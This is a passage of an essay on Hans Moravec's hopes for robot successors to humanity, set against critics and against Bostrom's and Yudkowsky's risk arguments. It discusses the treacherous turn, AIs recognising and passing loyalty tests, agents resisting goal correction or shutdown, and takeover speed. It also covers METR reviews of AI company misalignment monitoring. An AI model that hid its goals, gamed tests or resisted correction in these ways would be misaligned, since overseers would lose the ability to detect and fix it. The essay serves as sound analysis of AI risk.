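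Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist, reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990 and called this passage one of the "more horrific" in the book. He objected that a patient might well not notice when a small part of the cortex stopped working. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would remain to notice anything, so the patient could go on reporting no difference while losing awareness.

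This is a good objection to the button. Pressing it shows whether the program sends the same signals as the neurons did. If it does, the patient will say that everything feels normal, but the test cannot show whether anyone is still there to feel it, which is what Moravec most needs to know.

Penrose's larger complaint was that Moravec took a disputed theory of mind for granted. The theory, which Penrose called strong AI, holds that any system that carries out the right computation is conscious, whatever it is made of. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer might simulate a brain perfectly and still feel nothing. Penrose believed that conscious thought involves physical processes that no computation can reproduce, so computers would never truly understand anything and humans would stay in charge. His expectation that humans would stay in charge looks much weaker now that AI systems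 prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, though Penrose could still deny that they understand their proofs. Searle's view has the worst consequences for Moravec's future, because the machines would take over and nobody would be conscious. Penrose described this as a surrender to "insentient robots".

Moravec answered critics of this kind. In *The Reference Library*, a review of *Robot* in *Analog*, Easton (1999) lists nine objections to thinking machines that the book addresses, including that machines can have no inner experience and that the consequences would be too dreadful. Moravec also replied directly to one reviewer of *Robot*, the philosopher Colin McGinn. McGinn had enjoyed the book's forecasts, but in *Hello, HAL* (1999) he called its remarks on consciousness "bizarre, confused, incomprehensible" and objected in particular to the idea that consciousness is an abstraction,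 like number, or a mere interpretation of what a brain does.

Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, defended the idea using Searle's thought experiment. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce sensible Chinese replies, and Searle concludes that following a program is not understanding. Moravec calculated that the person would need perhaps 50,000 years of paperwork for each second of real conversation. He argued that the understanding would be in the changing patterns of symbols on the paper, and saw no reason to look for it in the person.

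The philosopher Hilary Putnam had pointed out that if a mind exists wherever something can be interpreted as one, then minds should also exist in the moving particles of a rock. Putnam took this as a reason to reject the theory. Moravec accepted it, though he did not need to, and explored the consequences in his last chapter. But if every possible mind already exists under some interpretation of some rock, it hardly matters whether humans survive or whether anyone builds mind children.

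Moravec also hoped that the machines would bring back the dead. *Mind Children* describes a hypothetical simulator, made from the matter of a neutron star, that models the Earth's surface atom by atom and runs time forwards and backwards. Moravec thought simulated people would be as real as anyone else, and that the machines could give them robot bodies. He told Platt that robots would re-create us many times over, and that we are therefore probably living in a simulation already. Penrose called the idea of recovering the past this way "a total misconception", because nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough, however powerful the computer. Moravec almost conceded this in his own description of the simulator, quoted by Leithauser. It would make random choices at key points and produce "different plausible outcomes", so the people it re-created would not necessarily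 be the ones who had died.

Moving into a machine would not preserve a person for long either. Moravec expected transferred minds to share memories and to replace their own talents with better ones from other people. He wrote in 1978 that this would cause "a gradual erosion of individuality" and create a single community mind. An Ex who refused to change would risk falling behind, with the result Moravec had described. Leithauser suggested that mortality shapes human life so deeply that a person who could not die might no longer be human.

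### The danger of standing still

Moravec's last reason was that trying to hold back the growth of machine culture would be worse. In 1978 he called it "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide", because sooner or later a deadly virus would evolve, an asteroid would hit the Earth, the sun would fail, or invaders would arrive from a culture that had not slowed itself down. He made the same case to Platt in 1995, citing ice ages and incurable diseases among the threats.

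This argument works against stopping forever, but it is a poor one against waiting. Our species has survived natural hazards for about 3,000 centuries, so the risk of extinction from them in any one century is probably small. Even if that risk is as high as one in a thousand, people who used a century's delay to raise the chance of a good outcome with machines by one percentage point would gain ten times what they had risked. Disasters that humans cause are more likely than natural ones, but faster technology brings many of the human-caused ones closer.

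Some of the dangers could be averted without wild machines. Moravec expected robots on asteroids to steer threatening asteroids away from Earth, and obedient robots could do that. If a virus would be a catastrophe because it killed everyone, a takeover that killed everyone would be one too. Such a takeover counts as a rescue only for someone who already accepts that the machines are our children, so the argument from catastrophe cannot persuade anyone who doubts that.

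### People who do not agree

Platt asked about the rights of people who do not want any of this. Moravec, who Platt says was growing a little impatient, replied that "they'll get used to it" and ought to enjoy the wealth. He also said that nobody would force them, and that people would choose whether to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that talks as if it loved them.

Those are real choices, but nobody in that sequence chooses the takeover. Each buyer decides only whether to buy one machine, and the Exes' arrival would also affect people who never bought any. Moments earlier Moravec had told Platt that progress "is inflicted on people", just as evolution is, and that people like him were mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. If people could not stop this future, he could hardly claim that they would choose it.

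Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reacted most fiercely. Platt reports that he complained *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, but does not give his reasons. Weizenbaum had argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not hand some things over to computers even if computers can do them, and Moravec proposed to hand over everything. The comparison is unfair, because Moravec wanted to give every human a pension. But his theory is still worrying, because treating the end of a population as evolution taking its course gives an excuse to anyone who helps to bring that end about.

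Moravec later stopped speaking publicly for almost two decades (Gwern, *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, 2026). He then gave an interview at the age of 77, described in Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), in which he said that AI was broadly on the course he had predicted. He still thought that no species lasts for ever and that it would be natural, not evil, for machines to succeed us. But he conceded that the succession might end in an Oedipal conflict, in which the machines turn on their human parents.

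He also admitted that he had been wrong to expect advanced AI to consist of modules that people program for particular functions. Neural networks develop their abilities from data, and he had not foreseen how quickly they would become able to pass the Turing test. According to Huxiu, he concluded that people cannot fully control such systems by writing code and are even less able to restrain AI than he had thought.

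This affects Moravec's safeguards as well as the timetable. Inbuilt laws depended on programmers being able to write a machine's motives into a simple module, and the decency of ex-companies depended on those laws surviving as a constitution. If nobody can write the laws in reliably, the ex-companies will inherit much less decency. Moravec thought humans would have to make way in any case, and he seems to have given up much of his reassurance without becoming more alarmed.

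## Where Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree with him

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky share most of Moravec's forecast. Like him, they expect superintelligence and think it could end human dominance. Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher in California who has written about AI alignment since the early 2000s.

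Bostrom took part of his own forecast from Moravec. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he put the upper limit on the brain's computing power at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, about 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. For the lower limit he used Moravec's estimate from the retina, 10¹⁴, which he predicted the best supercomputers would reach between 2004 and 2008. In a 2005 postscript he noted that an IBM machine had passed Moravec's figure, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He also publicised Moravec's paper on the subject in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998), a mailing-list message about the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

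In the 1998 paper, Bostrom called it "a contentious topic" whether programming could guarantee that superintelligences would stay obedient, or at least harmless. He expected people to build them even without that guarantee, partly because people might not regard the gradual displacement of biological humans as necessarily bad. This describes Moravec well, though Bostrom didn't name anyone who held that view.

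Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky seems to have responded directly to Moravec's views on danger. Yudkowsky did criticise Moravec in a 2021 essay, but for forecasting AI from the brain's computing power. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments about danger concern superintelligence in general, so they also apply to Moravec's robot corporations, which would be superintelligent.

### Whether a robot can enjoy obeying

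Moravec thought engineers could build a robot that enjoys serving people. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports this view. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, whether that is human welfare or counting the grains of sand on a beach.

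Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, with minor exceptions such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. One objection, which Yudkowsky roughly believed in his youth, is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly without whatever faculty that understanding requires.

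Moravec's plan for obedient robot corporations depends on the thesis, because if great intelligence brought its own goals with it, the corporations would stop wanting to obey as they became more intelligent. Bostrom agrees that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he doubts that it would be easy. He thinks a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build. The thesis is a bigger problem for Moravec's hopes for the Exes, because it gives no reason to expect a mind to be decent just because it is advanced.

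Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is about the means such agents would choose. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, builds better technology and controls more matter and energy. People might switch it off, and they are made of matter it could use. It may cooperate with them while cooperation yields more digits, but if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". A modest goal may not prevent this. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it valued.

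Moravec could reply that his robots would have the law among their final goals, so a lawful company would let a court dissolve it. This is fair, since Bostrom claims only that the convergent reasons hold for a wide range of goals. However, the loopholes most useful to a company would then be those that let it gain resources or avoid being switched off, and these would also be the most harmful.

Bostrom's argument about changing an agent's goals is harder to answer. An agent usually has reason to keep its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still wants them later. Suppose a robot corporation's inbuilt laws define fraud slightly wrongly. By those laws, a correction would make the company act worse in future, so it has a reason to resist. Moravec would need another law that made companies welcome amendments, and his engineers would have to get that one right from the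 start.

Bostrom also lists cases where an agent would willingly change its goals. For example, it might adopt honesty as a final goal and let trading partners verify this, because they would then offer it better deals. That supports Moravec's expectation that Exes would value a reputation for decency, though only towards beings worth trading with.

### Errors that stay hidden

Moravec allowed a period for tuning the laws, but people can tune them only if they can see what is wrong. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how an AI might keep them from seeing it, and he called this the treacherous turn. While an AI is weak, its makers can alter it or shut it down if it misbehaves. If it has goals they would reject and is clever enough to understand its position, its best plan is to behave well until it is too strong for anyone to stop.

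Suppose, for illustration, that engineers think there is a 20% chance that a machine is disloyal, and they have a test that every loyal machine passes and 90% of disloyal ones fail. If the machine passes, the chance that it is disloyal falls to about 2%. But if a disloyal machine is clever enough to recognise the test and always pass it, the chance stays at 20%, however often the engineers repeat the test.

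Yudkowsky draws a harsher conclusion. He argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that people must align a dangerously powerful AI correctly at the first critical attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here the first failure could kill everyone. Practice on weaker systems helps less than one would hope, because none of them has been in a position to defeat its makers. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

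Moravec's design contains a good answer to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. His planner has no goals of its own, so it has no reason to deceive anyone, and engineers could inspect the simple module that holds the company's goals instead of inferring those goals from the company's behaviour. He also expected the engineers to have practised for decades on robots too simple to deceive anyone.

As Moravec has conceded, nobody builds advanced AI this way, so his best answer does not apply to existing systems. A neural network learns its abilities and any motives it has through the same training, and engineers cannot inspect the motives directly.

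Another reply is that real AI systems have so far misbehaved visibly, which gives people a chance to correct them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that after a recent wave of misalignment incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for success, to improve safety. This looks much like the tuning Moravec had in mind. But Cotra adds that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

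The most useful current evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

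The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They found no model hiding its goals, so the review does not confirm the treacherous turn. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In either case, good results today would be weaker evidence about later models.

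The reason behind METR's verdict matters more for Moravec's scheme than the verdict itself. He wanted machines that are far more capable than people and whose goals make them safe. Present models seem to be safe largely because of what they cannot yet do. That safety disappears as the models improve, and it is no evidence that anyone can build machines with safe goals.

### Many companies or one

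Moravec assumes in his police clauses that the lawful companies together can match a rogue. Whether they can depends on how fast machines improve and how widely the improvements spread.

Bostrom warned in 1998 that once AI reaches human level, it could help build better AI, which could then help build even better AI. Machines could also copy skills from one another, so once one had mastered a field, later ones would not need to repeat the training. In 2012 he added that the first superintelligence might gain "a decisive advantage" and use it to shape the whole future.

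Speed matters because it determines how much more capable a six-month lead makes a company than its rivals. If ability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals, and together they can still restrain it. If ability doubles every two weeks, six months is 13 doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable.

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could go from modest ability to overwhelming power within weeks or less by improving its own design. He pointed out that fairly small changes to an ape's brain had produced a species that took over the planet. An AI could also rewrite its own methods, which evolution never did, so he thought economic history offered little help in forecasting its progress.

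Hanson argued from the history of farming and industry, which each made the world economy grow much faster. No farm or factory took over the world, because others copied the innovations or bought the products. He thought intelligence consists mostly of many useful tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no single team could produce these faster than everyone else combined. He accepted that the economy might one day double in weeks or months. He disagreed with Yudkowsky less about speed than about whether one project would keep the gains to itself.

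Events so far partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies have built comparable systems by similar methods, and knowledge has leaked freely between them, as Hanson would expect. But general-purpose models have acquired many skills through one kind of training, rather than by collecting separate tools from separate suppliers, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

There is now also some evidence of Bostrom's feedback loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in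 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The speed-up would have to grow well beyond a doubling of the pace before it could produce a takeover in weeks or let one company leave the rest helpless. Even a doubling, though, differs greatly from Moravec's timetable, in which machines would begin to design their successors only in the 2030s.

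Competition among equals would also remove some of Bostrom's own worries. He wrote that competition complicates the convergent reasons to seize resources in ways nobody yet fully understood, since a latecomer may find everything already taken. Moravec could fairly say that his antitrust clauses aim to keep companies evenly matched. But the clauses would not make humans safe in the long run, because they would hardly bind the Exes, whom Moravec accepted as worthy successors.

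### What successors would be worth

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky thinks a good future must contain biological humans. Bostrom says that whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon seems to make no fundamental moral difference. But both doubt that machines that won an open competition would have lives of any value.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution can be trusted to keep producing good results because it has done so until now. He points out that the record is a biased sample. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, all observers would still live on the lucky planets and see a history of progress.

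He then describes two ways in which minds could grow more complex while everything valuable disappeared. In the first, people who have uploaded themselves into computers hire specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and lose out, like people who knit their own cardigans. Eventually the economy may consist of modules linked in whatever way works best. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society" because it would be extremely rich but have nobody conscious in it to benefit.

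In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except drudgery. Humour, love, games and art helped our ancestors to survive or find mates, but they may not help beings that reproduce by copying themselves. Displays that use a lot of resources could survive as proof of quality, like a peacock's tail, but an auditor could prove it using fewer resources.

The first of these scenarios is uncomfortably close to Moravec's own account of life in space. In *The Age of Robots*, Exes barter skills and "entire personalities", while parts of larger beings break away and evolve into parasites. Moravec admired this as an ecology far more diverse than Earth's. That diversity is his best argument, since among so many kinds of mind some would surely still play and enjoy themselves. Bostrom anticipates this by distinguishing a group that dies out from one that only shrinks as a share of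 the population, and he doubts that the playful minds could hold off the others forever. Moravec could add that, on his view of consciousness, a society of modules would still have experiences, but that would not help the workers in the second scenario.

Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to rule out either outcome, though he does not predict them. If competition does lead that way, he argues, only a "singleton" could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which need not be a world government. It is almost the opposite of Moravec's plan, which keeps control on Earth and gives Exes absolute freedom in space.

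Yudkowsky's claim is more sweeping. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he wrote that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. By metamorals he means the standards people use to revise their morals. He argues that human values have many parts, and that losing just one can ruin the rest. His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and repeat it indefinitely.

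Yudkowsky imagines an opponent who is happy to let the future go its own way, full of agents who are nothing like us but find great interest in their own goals. This is very near Moravec's attitude, although Yudkowsky names no one. Yudkowsky objects that anyone who pictures these agents as *interested* has already given them a human trait without noticing; he doesn't mind their being strange. The same objection applies to Moravec's explorers and traders. Moravec describes them as curious, enterprising and fond of their past, but gives little reason why machines selected for growth should have any of these traits.

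Moravec would reply that mind children inherit human values through human culture. But Exes would redesign themselves repeatedly, so they would be most likely to fail the part of Yudkowsky's condition that requires this inheritance to be "reliable."

The condition that a valuable future must preserve human morals may be too strict. A planet of contented elephants would have no human morals, yet most people would still value it much more than a planet of paperclips. Yudkowsky can answer that elephants and humans both got pleasure and affection from a shared evolutionary history, which machines lack. Elephants are therefore a poor guide to machines, but the example still weakens the claim that human morals in particular are indispensable.

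### Their positions now

Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic. He and Soares argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Their main reason is that engineers grow modern AI rather than design it, so nobody can choose its goals. Moravec concedes much of this in his recent remarks about neural networks. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt work on superintelligence everywhere by treaty, control the necessary chips, and be ready to enforce the treaty against data centres that break it. Moravec thought no such effort could succeed for long.

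Bostrom has moved the other way, at least in emphasis. In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks what would be best for people alive today. Nearly all of them will die of age or disease if nothing changes, and superintelligence might prevent that, so he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On many of his assumptions, even a considerable risk of catastrophe is worth taking. He favours moving quickly towards the technology and then pausing, probably briefly, before full deployment.

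Bostrom's argument resembles Moravec's warning against standing still, but it makes a stronger case against waiting, because a century's delay matters much less to a species than to a person of seventy. It doesn't support letting robots displace humans, because the patient has to survive the operation to benefit from it. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, although they would lose the most if the operation failed.

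Bostrom also comes closer to Moravec on institutions. In his 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he proposes that one or more companies develop advanced AI and that investors all over the world be able to buy their shares. Governments would set safety rules, and the companies would have stronger internal governance and protection against expropriation. Bostrom prefers this in some respects to a secret national project because it uses already tested corporate law, and because countries that own part of the leading company have less reason to fear its success.

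Moravec relied on corporate law too, but he wanted to distribute the wealth through taxes and pensions. Bostrom's plan is closer to James Albus's idea of giving every citizen stock, except that people would have to buy the shares. Anyone who couldn't afford shares would depend on their government to invest for them or tax the profits, as Moravec's pensioners would. A share also protects its owner only while the company obeys the courts. Bostrom leaves that obedience to corporate governance, government rules and whatever alignment the engineers achieve, whereas Moravec wanted to build it into the company's motives.
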